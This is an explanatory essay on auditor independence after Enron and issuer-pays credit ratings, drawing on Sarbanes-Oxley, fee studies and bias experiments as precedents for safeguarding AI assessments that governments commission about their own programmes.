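# Auditor independence and issuer-pays conflicts as precedents for government-paid AI assessment

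## The parties to a paid assessment and the argument from precedent

Auditor independence is the requirement that the accountant who checks a company's books have no interest or relationship that could bias the audit. In credit rating, the issuer-pays conflict arises because the borrower that issues bonds also pays the agency that rates them. In both industries, the party being examined hires the examiner, and regulators have worked for decades to keep this arrangement from biasing the results. The best-known effort is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed.

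Some of the judgements that governments buy now come from AI systems. A ministry can ask such a system to estimate what a programme achieved, forecast its cost, or judge whether it deserves more money, and may already have told the public which answer it expects. An AI assessment is a judgement of fact or merit that an AI system produces. AI evaluation, which is also needed, tests the AI system itself. Auditors and rating agencies are useful precedents for AI assessment only to the extent that the arrangements match, so it helps to know who does what in each.

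### What an audit and a credit rating are

Each year a company's directors draw up accounts of what it earned, what it owns and what it owes. Shareholders and lenders act on those accounts but can't check them against the company's records. An external auditor, usually an accounting firm, examines both and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions big enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. The opinion does not guarantee that the company will prosper.

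Accountants do similar work on things other than past accounts, such as a factory's emissions or a hospital's waiting times, and they call all work of this kind assurance. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for that wider work, allows two strengths of conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion. Limited assurance takes less work and yields a weaker conclusion, roughly that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest a material misstatement, though a hurried reader may not notice the difference.

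Outsiders rely on audits partly because national laws often require them, as IAASB (2021) notes, and so do a company's own stakeholders. These requirements would achieve little if nobody believed the results. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has argued that investors who doubt an auditor's independence will draw little confidence from its opinion and will be far less likely to buy the company's securities.

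A credit rating is a narrower assessment of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. The SEC's *The ABCs of Credit Ratings* describes the usual scale, which runs from AAA down to D for default, with grades of BBB- and above considered "investment grade". The grades are relative. An AAA bond is less likely to default than a BBB bond, but some AAA bonds do default, and the grade covers neither the bond's price nor how easily its owner could sell it. Ratings let investors compare thousands of borrowers without studying each one, and S&P Global's *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024), from one of the three dominant agencies, also lists borrowers among the users. Regulators account for some of the reliance on ratings. In 1975, the SEC began using the dominant agencies' ratings in its net capital rule, which requires securities brokers to hold enough liquid assets to meet their debts, according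 to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*.

Ratings are harder to check than accounts because they are forecasts. An auditor can compare a figure in the accounts with an invoice or a bank statement, but a single default doesn't prove a rating wrong. The SEC tells investors that there is no agreed method for measuring the accuracy of ratings, and US law bars it from regulating their substance or the methods used to produce them.

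### Four roles

Every paid assessment has a payer, who commissions and pays for it; a subject, the person or thing being assessed; an assessor, who makes the judgement; and a relying party, who acts on it. The IAASB calls them the engaging party, responsible party, practitioner and intended users. It requires the practitioner, responsible party and intended users to be separate from one another, but does not require the engaging party to be separate from them. According to ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, the practitioner may be hired by the responsible party, the users or both together.

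| Arrangement | Payer | Subject | Assessor | Relying party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | The company | The company, through its accounts | An accounting firm | Shareholders, lenders, the investing public |
| Issuer-paid rating | The borrower | The borrower or its bonds | A rating agency | Investors, and regulators whose rules use ratings |
| Investor-paid rating | Subscribers, mostly investors | The borrower or its bonds | A rating agency | The same subscribers |
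| AI assessment bought by a ministry | The ministry | The ministry's own programme | An AI system, together with its supplier and its operator | The minister, parliament or the public, depending on who reads it |

The largest rating agencies work on the issuer-pays model, and so, in effect, do auditors. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, a 2020 dissent from a loosening of the SEC's auditor independence rules, two SEC commissioners wrote that companies hire and pay their own watchdogs. They quoted the legal scholar Lynn Stout, who had remarked that people in that position are "not going to choose the toughest animal around." The commissioners added that they did not mean to impugn anyone's motives and attributed the conflict to the arrangement.

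Investor-pays, in which the people who rely on the assessment pay for it, removes the issuer-pays conflict but creates another. An investor who already owns a bond gains from a high grade, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply, or has bet that its price will fall, gains from a low one. The SEC lists this as a separate conflict of interest.

In the last row of the table, several parties share the assessor's role. A supplier provides the AI system, and an operator, the organisation that deploys it, writes its standing instructions. The operator may be the ministry itself. In ordinary assurance work, the IAASB makes the practitioner responsible for deciding which checks to run, when, and how extensively, whatever the client or the users would prefer, and solely responsible for the conclusion. It treats "agreed-upon procedures" engagements separately. In these, the client and accountant agree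 on the steps, and the accountant reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. A ministry that words the question, selects the documents and writes the system's instructions has taken over much of the assessor's work, but the system's output will still read like an independent conclusion.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The SEC (2021), in its rule for auditors of US public companies, asks for independence "both in fact and in appearance." An assessor is independent in fact when no interest or relationship sways their judgement. One test is whether the assessor would have reached the same figure had the payer hoped for a different one. An assessor is independent in appearance when a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe that the judgement was not swayed.

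Under its general standard, the SEC will not recognise an accountant as independent if the accountant is incapable of objective and impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor "with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances" would conclude as much. The SEC looks first at whether a relationship gives auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, makes auditors check their own work, has the auditor act as the client's management, or makes the auditor an advocate for the client. Munter (2022), in a statement on the SEC's site, called this standard the heart of the independence rule. It may soon matter more, because a senior SEC official has proposed that the separate US audit regulator scrap its own independence rules and use the SEC's, according to Business Report's *The SEC may make audits less complicated*.

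Outsiders cannot observe whether an assessor is independent in fact, and often the assessor cannot either. Cook (1950), explaining the purpose of the SEC's rules, wrote that influences on an accountant's judgement are most dangerous when the accountant does not notice them, so a person of complete integrity may still lack independence. He thought guarding the public against this unconscious bias was by far the rules' most important purpose, ahead of catching accountants who knowingly sign false accounts. This explains why the rules forbid relationships that a stranger can verify, such as shareholdings, loans and jobs for relatives, and do not try to judge the accountant's state of mind.

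The appearance of independence also matters in its own right. In the 1984 *Arthur Young* case, which the two dissenting commissioners quote, the US Supreme Court held that accounts must be accurate and that the public must also perceive them as accurate. An honest report does not affect decisions if nobody believes it. It is worse for the reader if an assessor appears independent but shades a figure in the hope of being hired again.

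### A ministry and its 100,000 jobs

A hypothetical ministry has announced that its training programme put 100,000 people into work, but the evidence supports about 40,000, with a range of 25,000 to 55,000. The ministry now commissions an AI assessment of the programme.

The gap can arise without anyone lying. Suppose 100,000 trainees did have a job a year after the course, but a comparison with similar people who never enrolled suggests that about 60,000 of them would have found one anyway. Then 100,000 is the correct number of trainees in work, but only about 40,000 are in work because of the programme. The IAASB calls the measures used in such a case criteria, and notes that two reasonable sets of criteria can give different results for the same thing. For example, one firm might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases. The IAASB therefore has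 the practitioner decide whether the criteria are suitable, including whether they are neutral and whether they omit anything that would affect the users' decisions. If the ministry settles which question to ask before the AI system receives any evidence, nobody is responsible for that check.

The range gives an assessor who wants to please further room to do so. The assessor can't honestly write 100,000, which is nearly twice the top of the range, but can truthfully write "as many as 55,000", which is 15,000 above the central estimate.

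Suppose first that only the minister will read the assessment, to decide whether to expand the programme. The minister then both pays for the assessment and relies on it, and its subject is the directorate that runs the training. This resembles an investor-paid rating. The IAASB provides for a similar arrangement in which senior managers commission a report on work that lower-level managers run directly but for which the senior managers are ultimately responsible. An overly favourable figure would hurt the minister, who might spend more on a programme that does less than it seems to. This is the basis for the objection that a government buying advice for its own use wants the truth.

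These roles can overlap, though. The minister announced the 100,000, and so is partly the subject as well. If the minister counts as the subject and nobody else will read the report, the exercise isn't assurance under the profession's rules, since ICAEW's *The five elements* requires at least one intended user other than the responsible party. If the directorate signs the contract and passes the result up to the minister, the subject is also the payer, and the minister is an outsider who depends on an assessor that somebody else chose.

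Now suppose the ministry publishes the assessment to win a vote in parliament on the programme's funding. The ministry is both payer and subject, like a borrower that pays for its own credit rating. The relying parties are the members who vote and the public they represent. They had no say in the choice of AI system and may never see its instructions. An inflated figure does the ministry little harm and may win the vote, while a bad decision harms people who had no part in commissioning the assessment. Appearance matters far more here than in the private case. An opposition member who knows that the ministry picked the system and wrote the question has reason to discount the result, even if 40,000 is an honest estimate.

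A private report can also become public. The minister reads it in confidence, likes the number and publishes it, but might not have done so had the number been 40,000. ICAEW warns practitioners about reports that reach people who were not party to the engagement and may not understand the report's purpose. When the eventual users are unknown, it advises taking the job only if the practitioner can at least identify a typical user, because otherwise the practitioner can't tell which criteria are suitable. If the ministry's report is published, its typical user is a member of parliament deciding about money, who needs to know how many jobs the programme caused.

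### The argument from precedent

The argument that governments should surround the AI assessments they buy with protections borrowed from auditing and credit rating rests on five premises.

1. The payer wants a particular conclusion. A company's directors want a clean audit opinion, a borrower wants a high grade, and the ministry, at least when it plans to publish, wants a number near 100,000. The premise concerns what the payer stands to gain, and it holds of a payer who sincerely believes the preferred answer.

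2. The payer controls selection, payment or renewal. Any one of these is enough. The ministry can choose among AI suppliers, refuse to pay for a report it dislikes, or give next year's contract to somebody else. An assessor whom the payer could neither choose, starve nor replace would have little to fear from disappointing it.

3. The judgement therefore leans. The lean is the difference between the figure the assessor reports and the figure the same assessor would have reported had the payer had no preference. If that second figure is 40,000 and the report gives 55,000, the lean is 15,000, although 55,000 lies within the evidence. The word "therefore" makes a causal claim, that the payer's wish and the payer's control together produce the shift. A single high figure can't establish it, since honest assessors err upward too, so the evidence has to come from many cases in which the payer's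 interest or control varied.

4. Certain protections reduce the lean. Candidates include a ban on selling other services to the party under assessment, a rule that somebody other than the subject picks the assessor, and a backcheck, in which a second, independent assessor measures a sample of the same cases. The claim is about independence in fact. A protection that leaves the figures where they were and only makes readers more trusting does not satisfy the premise, and could do harm.

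5. AI assessment for governments shares the features that make those protections work. A general resemblance between a ministry and a company is not enough. The ban on auditors' owning shares in their clients works, so far as it works, because a person who owns shares gains when the price rises; for it to carry over, something in an AI assessment has to play the part of the shares. The supplier's hope of the next government contract might. The premise also covers the other side of the transaction. A company that leans on its auditor answers to a regulator outside the company, while a ministry that leans on an AI supplier belongs to the same state that would have to write the rule and enforce it.

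## Auditor independence after Enron

The current US rules for auditors date from 2002, when Congress responded to Enron's collapse. They rest on the theory that Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, went easy on Enron because Enron bought so many other services from it. Researchers have tested this theory on thousands of other companies, with conflicting results. Laboratory experiments suggest that working for a client can sway a person's judgement even when no extra money depends on it.

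### What Andersen did for Enron

Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of these partnerships and took a share of their profits. Andersen audited and approved the accounts. In October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. It then restated its accounts back to 1997 and filed for bankruptcy in December. That month Andersen's head of global auditing told a Senate committee that the firm's judgement about one partnership had "turned out to be wrong", according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001).

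For 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002), another $27 million for consulting. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, the checking that a company does on itself. It advised on partnerships that its own auditors then had to judge. An inquiry for Enron's board, led by the director William Powers, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these partnerships.

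At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen's managers discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and concluded that they could manage the risks, according to documents described by Fox News (2015). Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, later denied that the fees had made the firm less vigilant. In a television interview reported by CFO magazine, he said that Enron brought in a fraction of 1% of the fees of a $10 billion organisation.

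That was true of the firm, but individual partners run audits, and a partner's career can depend on one account. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) make this point in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and add that Andersen had an internal group responsible for holding auditors to the highest standards, but senior managers overruled its recommendations on Enron.

None of this proves that the money influenced the audit. An auditor who made an honest mistake or was deceived by the client might have signed the same accounts. The accounting scholars DeFond and Francis, who reviewed the research in 2005, saw no evidence that consulting fees caused Andersen's failure at Enron.

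### Four principles and five threats

Enron helps illustrate the four relationships that the SEC looks at first when judging independence. An auditor who shares an interest with the client, for instance by expecting $100 million a year from it, gains when the client looks healthy. Auditors who check their own work can't fault the client without faulting themselves, and Andersen was in this position after it advised on Enron's partnerships. An auditor who acts as the client's management reports on their own decisions, and one who argues the client's case in court has publicly committed to a conclusion before the audit starts.

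Much of the profession outside the United States follows the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants, which names five threats:

- Self-interest: the accountant has a financial or other stake that could influence their judgement.
- Self-review: the accountant has to evaluate earlier work by themselves or their firm.
- Advocacy: the accountant promotes the client's position so far that it compromises their objectivity.
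- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client.
- Intimidation: pressure, real or perceived, deters the accountant from acting objectively.

The code's familiarity and intimidation threats have no direct counterpart among the SEC's four principles, though US law deals with both elsewhere. The code also leaves more to the accountant's judgment. It bans some services outright, but otherwise the accountant must identify each threat, decide how serious it is, and remove it, reduce it with safeguards or turn the work down. This procedure depends on accountants noticing their own conflicts, so it will miss the most dangerous influences if Cook was right in 1950 that these are the ones that go unnoticed.

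### The Sarbanes-Oxley provisions

The SEC had tried to ban much of this work before Enron fell. In June 2000 it proposed a list of forbidden services that included designing a client's financial systems and doing its internal audit. The accounting firms lobbied hard against the proposal and sharply increased their political donations, Moore and colleagues recount, and members of Congress pressed the SEC's chairman to retreat. The final rule, *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, relied mostly on making companies disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other work. Two years later Congress returned to the SEC's original list of forbidden services.

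Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from keeping the books of a company it audits, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, doing its actuarial work or running its internal audit, because the firm would then be auditing its own figures. The firm also may not act as the company's management, recruit its executives, serve as its broker or investment banker, or provide legal and expert services unrelated to the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that the act created, can add to the list and exempt firms case by case. Moore and colleagues object to those exemptions and to the omission of tax work, which auditors may still sell to the companies they audit.

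**Pre-approval (section 202).** The audit committee, a group of outside directors on the company's board, must approve in advance any service the auditor can still legally provide. This is meant to stop executives from using consulting contracts to reward or punish the auditor. Non-audit work can go ahead without advance approval if it comes to no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year, nobody recognised it as non-audit work at the time, and the committee approves it before the audit ends.

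**Partner rotation (section 203).** The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step aside after five years. This limits their familiarity with the client and brings in someone with no past approvals of their own to defend. The firm keeps the client, though, so the new partner still works for a firm that has earlier opinions to defend and wants to be rehired. Moore and colleagues propose requiring companies to change audit firms on a fixed schedule.

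Under the cooling-off rule in section 206, a firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer worked on that company's audit for the firm in the preceding year. The aim is to stop auditors from going easy on a company they hope will hire them, and to keep a new finance chief from negotiating with recent teammates. Moore and colleagues misdescribe the provision as a limit on audit firms hiring their clients' executives, and conclude that the act does nothing about clients hiring auditors. The act does restrict such hiring, which they rightly say is more common than the reverse, but only for four top posts and their equivalents, and only for a year.

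Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits company officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. A finance chief who threatens to dismiss the auditor unless a false figure stands is an obvious case. One who only sounds disappointed is much harder to catch, although an auditor who wants to keep the client may hear the same threat.

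In 2003, the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* added the provisions on auditors' services, rotation and employment to the agency's regulations. The SEC loosened those regulations in 2020, over the dissent of the two commissioners quoted earlier. According to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Updates Auditor Independence Rules* (2020), the SEC argued that some relationships broke the rules on technical grounds without necessarily impairing objectivity, and that audit committees were spending time on trivial breaches. Under one change, auditors of domestic companies filing with the SEC for the first time need to have met its independence rules for only one past year, provided they met other applicable standards before that. A summary by the audit firm Grant Thornton, *SEC amends certain auditor independence requirements*, points out that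 the SEC did not change how it decides whether a non-audit service is allowed.

The SEC could not have lifted the 2002 bans by itself, because they are in a statute. The proposal that the PCAOB scrap its own independence rules and use the SEC's is still unresolved in 2026. It would leave the statutory provisions in place, but it would still matter where the PCAOB's rules go further, such as in stopping auditors from marketing aggressive tax schemes to the companies they audit.

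### Do consulting fees bend the audit?

Researchers can't tell from a single audit whether the auditor favored the client, so they look across many companies for signs of leniency in public records and check whether those signs are more common where consulting fees are high. The fee disclosures that began in 2001 made this possible on a large scale.

*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first batch of fee disclosures required by the SEC. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, the sample was 3,074 companies outside the financial sector that filed between February and June 2001. When the SEC wrote its rule, it had data suggesting that about a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditors. In the sample, more than 95% did,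 and those services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

The researchers then looked at companies whose profits landed within a penny per share of what stock analysts had forecast. Companies with high consulting fees fell just short less often than those with low fees, and they more often hit the forecast or beat it by a penny. Moving from the lowest quarter of companies to the highest, ranked by the share of fees paid for non-audit services, raised a typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the forecast by 8%. Companies with high fees also had larger discretionary accruals, which are gaps between reported profit and cash received that a model of normal behaviour in the industry does not explain. Such gaps can be a sign that managers are choosing when to book income. A third check found no relationship between fees and whether companies reported small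 increases in profit.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, examined going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the next year. An auditor afraid of losing a client would presumably issue fewer of them. The researchers found no significant link between these warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees, even when they allowed for the possibility that fees and opinions influence each other.

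*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared companies that had to correct, or restate, their published accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that did not, and broke down the fees they paid their auditors by type of service. Neither information system design nor internal auditing, two of the services that Congress had banned, was significantly and positively linked with restatements. Companies that bought more tax services restated less often. The only non-audit services positively linked with restatements were in a miscellaneous class that made up 4.6% of total fees.

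The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Letting a client book some income early to gain a penny per share may break no rule and poses little risk to the auditor. An auditor who withholds a warning from a company that then collapses can expect lawsuits. A conflict of interest could therefore affect small, defensible choices but not serious ones, much as the ministry's assessor could stretch to the top of the range but not past it. This reading would reconcile the three studies, but it depends on the Frankel result, which later researchers struggled to reproduce. *Non-audit service fees and audit quality* (Lim and Tan, 2008) cites two 2003 studies that found no link between non-audit fees and either accruals or meeting forecasts. Its own tests found a weak link or none with accruals, across 4,943 company-years, and no link with narrowly meeting forecasts.

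An auditor's dependence on a client is also hard to measure. Frankel and colleagues relied mainly on the share of fees that came from non-audit services, but a small company can spend three-quarters of its bill on consulting and still contribute little to its auditor's revenue. Enron's share was about 52%, roughly the average in their sample, although its total bill was enormous. Critics therefore argue that total fees are a better measure of dependence. Frankel and colleagues also compared each client's fees with those of the auditor's other clients.

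The figures are also only correlations. Companies that buy a lot of consulting may be growing faster or be better at managing analysts' expectations, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure.

*Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a meta-analysis of many such studies, puts the overall correlation between high non-audit fees and poor reporting at 0.02, which explains about 0.04% of the variation between companies. When the measures were separated, high fees were associated with more earnings management, fewer going-concern warnings and a weaker investor response to announced profits. Lim and Tan take weaker investor responses to earnings surprises to suggest that high non-audit fees damage independence in appearance, but they find the evidence of damage to independence in fact weak or absent. They acknowledge that the measures may be too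 crude to detect it.

The researchers had interests too. Jere Francis, an auditing scholar quoted in the meta-analysis, noted that leading journals seldom publish replications or null results but did so here, and suspected this was partly because the Frankel study had upset the accounting establishment. Palmrose, a co-author of the restatement study, held a professorship named after the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and had attacked the SEC's 2000 rule in print. Neither fact shows that anyone's numbers are wrong.

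Studies of later years have not settled the question. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors who earned higher non-audit fees from financially distressed clients were less likely to issue going-concern warnings. Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* describes a study of 561 US audit offices from 2004 to 2013, after the bans took effect. When audit fees fell, offices put more effort into selling other services, and their clients had to correct their accounts more often. These corrections may have resulted more from distraction than from compromised independence, and an independence rule would do little to prevent distraction.

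Taken together, the studies support at most a small average effect from extra consulting fees. They provide much less evidence about the effect of companies choosing and paying their own auditors, because every company studied did so. The fee data compare auditors who depend on a client for an audit fee with auditors who depend on it for somewhat more money.

### The case for letting auditors consult

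Accounting firms have long replied that consulting makes audits better, because someone who has installed a company's inventory system knows where the errors will be. Economists call this knowledge spillover, and it could explain the null results if the gain in knowledge offsets a loss of independence. A related argument is that a firm with more business across many clients has a bigger reputation to protect, so it is less likely to risk that reputation for one client. Karen Nelson, who co-wrote the 2002 study that found harm, said that her results could not rule out such benefits, but that on average the harm seemed to outweigh them.

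Lim and Tan tested a version of this argument. They reasoned that auditors who specialise in an industry would learn more from consulting work and have more reputation to lose. Among financially distressed companies (1,692 company-years), specialists issued more going-concern warnings as their non-audit fees rose, while non-specialists did not. Investors also responded more strongly to earnings surprises when the company had bought non-audit services from a specialist. Specialisation made no difference to the results on accruals.

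That is reasonable evidence that the average hides two opposite effects, but it doesn't show that knowledge is the reason, since specialists may simply be more careful. Direct tests of spillover have given mixed results, and one 1993 study of an accounting firm's internal billing records cast doubt on the efficiencies that spillover should bring. The economist Dan Simunic, who set out much of the theory in 1984, cautioned that the accounting firm may keep part of any saving as extra profit. The client would then be more valuable to the firm, which would again threaten the auditor's independence.

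Knowing a client well doesn't remove the conflict that arises when an auditor reviews its own work. The firm that built a client's inventory system knows it best, but also has the most to lose by reporting that it doesn't work. A supplier that already runs a ministry's employment database would face the same conflict if the ministry asked it for an AI assessment of a training programme. It would understand the records better than any rival, but its estimate would depend on the quality of its own data.

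### Bias that the auditor does not notice

Moore and colleagues argued in 2006 that deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors. More often, in a process they call moral seduction, professionals gradually slant their conclusions under accumulating pressure while still believing they are impartial. Economic models of auditing, by contrast, usually assume that a biased auditor has chosen to be biased after weighing the client's money against the risk of getting caught.

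Moore and colleagues trace auditors' bias to ordinary habits of mind. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. They also find it easier to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to write one themselves, and an auditor's job is to approve or reject figures that the client has drawn up. People also tend to defend what they have already done. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who one year approves a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier approval. By the third year the auditor is signing accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will correct them before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are hiding the earlier violations together.

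On this account, the usual demand for proof of corruption is misplaced, because an auditor with unconscious bias would leave no incriminating memo. At the SEC's hearings in 2000, industry lobbyists pointed out that nobody had shown a single audit to be tainted by consulting work. The representative of the profession who told the SEC, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being," may well have believed it.

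The 2006 article presents a theory based on other people's experiments, many of them on topics far from accounting. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) then ran three experiments of their own, reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. In the first, 139 auditors at one of the four largest US firms read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle, though nine later withdrew their answers. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had hired them. The company group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time on average, against 21% for the investor group, a statistically significant difference. The company group's own valuations also favoured the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

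These auditors were not paid according to their answers and had no real client. They had also been recently hired from Andersen after its collapse, and they signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", so they had good reason to guard against bias. The comparison shows that the two groups differed, but not which was closer to the truth, since an investor deciding whether to buy has their own reasons to prefer caution. The 2006 theory implies that people more readily accept a figure someone else has proposed. One result counts against this, because it made no difference whether auditors first judged the company's figure or first worked out their own.

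The other two experiments supplied a benchmark. In each, 112 members of the public, in groups of four, negotiated the sale of a fictional company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each of them. After giving their public advice, the agents wrote down valuations that only the experimenter saw. They could earn $3 by coming within $3 million of the $14 million valuation set by a panel of professors, and had nothing to gain by slanting these private figures.

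| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents, average private valuation | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Buyers' agents, average private valuation | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| How much sellers' agents thought their role had raised their figure | $0.9 million | $1.1 million |
| How much buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure | $0.1 million | $0.6 million |

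The agents knew that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. In the third experiment, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

The second experiment also varied how agents earned money. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of their principal's gains, and some whatever future business the principal chose to give them. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, and agents on a fixed fee leaned toward their side too. In the third experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and the experimenters varied how well the agents knew their principals. Familiarity made no significant difference either, though agents who never met their principal leaned somewhat less.

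These results fit the weak findings on consulting fees. If acting for someone is enough to shift a judgement, a larger fee might change little. But the test of payment was weak, because the sums were only a few dollars and, with 56 agents spread over six conditions, only a large effect would have been detectable. The agents had also seen their principal's valuation before writing their own, so some of the difference between the two sides may come from anchoring, the pull of the first number a person sees, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for those valuations.

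If the bias is unconscious, heavier penalties will do little about it, because people don't correct an error they don't know they are making. Section 303 doesn't address it either, because it applies only when someone tries to corrupt the auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley's rules on relationships do better because they apply whatever the auditor's state of mind, but the auditor still works for the client, and in the experiments that alone was enough to produce the bias.

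Moore and colleagues suggested in 2006 that it would help if auditors answered to a different audience. They cite research in which people reason more self-critically when they have to justify themselves to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't guess. An auditor can always guess what the client would like. The ministry in the earlier example has announced its 100,000 jobs, so any human assessor it hires will know which answer it prefers. Only tests of AI systems can show whether the same knowledge would sway them.

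## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit ratings make it possible to compare assessors paid by those they assess with assessors paid by somebody else, which was not possible in the audit studies. The agencies sold their ratings to investors until the 1970s, then began charging borrowers instead, though not all in the same year.

### From subscribers to issuers

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, for railroad bonds, and by 1924 Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch had followed him. According to *The Issuer-Pays Model* (Whalen, 2016), a student thesis that draws on published histories, all four made their money by selling manuals of ratings to bond investors. Demand grew in 1936, when the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks in the US, barred banks from buying bonds that would now be rated below investment grade, so banks needed ratings before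 they could buy.

A rating is expensive to produce and almost free to copy. Suppose an agency spends $10,000 on rating a bond, and 200 investors would each pay $100 to see the result. If they all pay, the agency takes in $20,000 and makes a profit. If investors form groups of four and share one copy, the agency sells 50 copies for $5,000 and loses money, although the rating is worth as much to its readers as before. Economists call this free-riding. Raising the price gives investors more reason to share, and the agency has no practical way to stop them because the valuable part of a rating is a grade of a few letters, such as AAA, which is easy to pass on.

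Whalen says the photocopier made the free-riding problem acute. The agencies responded by charging issuers, who can't free-ride on anyone else and who gain when more investors see a good grade. Moody's began doing this in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Whalen puts issuers' fees at 90% to 95% of the agencies' annual revenue.

Regulation, as well as the photocopier, probably helps explain why borrowers began paying for ratings. Regulators had been writing ratings into their rules since the 1930s, so a borrower without a rating lost access to some buyers and had its own reason to pay. The SEC's capital rule of 1975 strengthened that reason, because it counted only ratings from agencies that the SEC recognised. The SEC then admitted few newcomers, and mergers left only Moody's, S&P and Fitch to sell borrowers a rating that regulators would accept.

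### Shopping and catering

An issuer that pays for its rating can get a flattering one in two ways. In ratings shopping, the issuer seeks several opinions and publishes only the best, while each agency keeps to its own standard. In catering, an agency lowers its standard to win or keep the issuer's business.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009 working paper; final version 2012) quotes the SEC's finding that an agency typically collected its fee only if it issued the rating. This made it easy for an issuer who disliked a preliminary rating to go to another agency. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledged that there was a lot of shopping for ratings, and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal and not been hired.

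Ratings shopping inflates ratings even when every agency is honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp proved this in a 2009 model in which agencies always report what they believe, but their beliefs contain errors. Suppose a bond has a 5% chance of default, and each agency's estimate is independently one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. A single agency will report 4% or 6% and will be right on average. If the issuer consults two agencies and publishes only the lower estimate, investors see 6% only when both agencies erred upward. That happens one time in four, so the average published estimate is 4.5%. With three agencies, the average falls to 4.25%.

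Skreta and Veldkamp's main point is that agencies disagree more about complex bonds, which gives the issuer more to choose from. If the bond is harder to analyse and each estimate is off by two points, the average published figure with two agencies is 4%, twice as far from the truth. A ministry could get the same effect by asking five AI systems the same question, or one system five times, and publishing the highest jobs figure, even if no supplier had skewed its system's answers.

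An investor who knows how many agencies the issuer consulted can correct for shopping, because a missing rating is bad news. The rating inflation in Skreta and Veldkamp's model therefore depends on some investors taking the published grade at face value. Disclosing every request for a rating would help those investors too. It would not help against catering, because the agencies might have inflated every disclosed rating.

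### When reputation is enough

The agencies' standard defence is that inflating grades to please issuers would ruin them. They would collect a few fees, but investors would then stop trusting the grades and issuers would stop paying for them. S&P told the SEC in 2002 that the value of its ratings business depended wholly on the market's confidence in its credibility.

The threat of losing its reputation deters an agency from shading a rating only if investors are likely enough to find out. Let *G* be what the agency gains by shading one rating, *L* the value it would lose if investors found out, and *p* the chance that they do. An agency that cares only about money shades the rating when *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. If *G* is $500,000 and *L* is $20 million, it does so whenever *p* is below 2.5%, even though it could lose forty times what it gains. At 2%, for example, the expected loss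 is only $400,000.

Bolton and colleagues derive a condition of this form. In their model a bond is either good or bad, and the agency receives a private signal that is right with a known probability. It then reports "good" or "bad", and the issuer decides whether to buy the report. No issuer pays for a "bad" report. An agency that has received a bad signal can therefore either report honestly, earn no fee and keep its future profits, or report "good", collect the fee and risk losing those profits if the bond defaults.

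The lie is exposed only if the signal was right and the bad bond defaults. If signals are right 80% of the time and bad bonds default 2.5% of the time, the chance of exposure is 80% of 2.5%, or 2%. The agency lies whenever the fee exceeds that chance multiplied by its future profits. This is the condition above with the rating fee as *G*.

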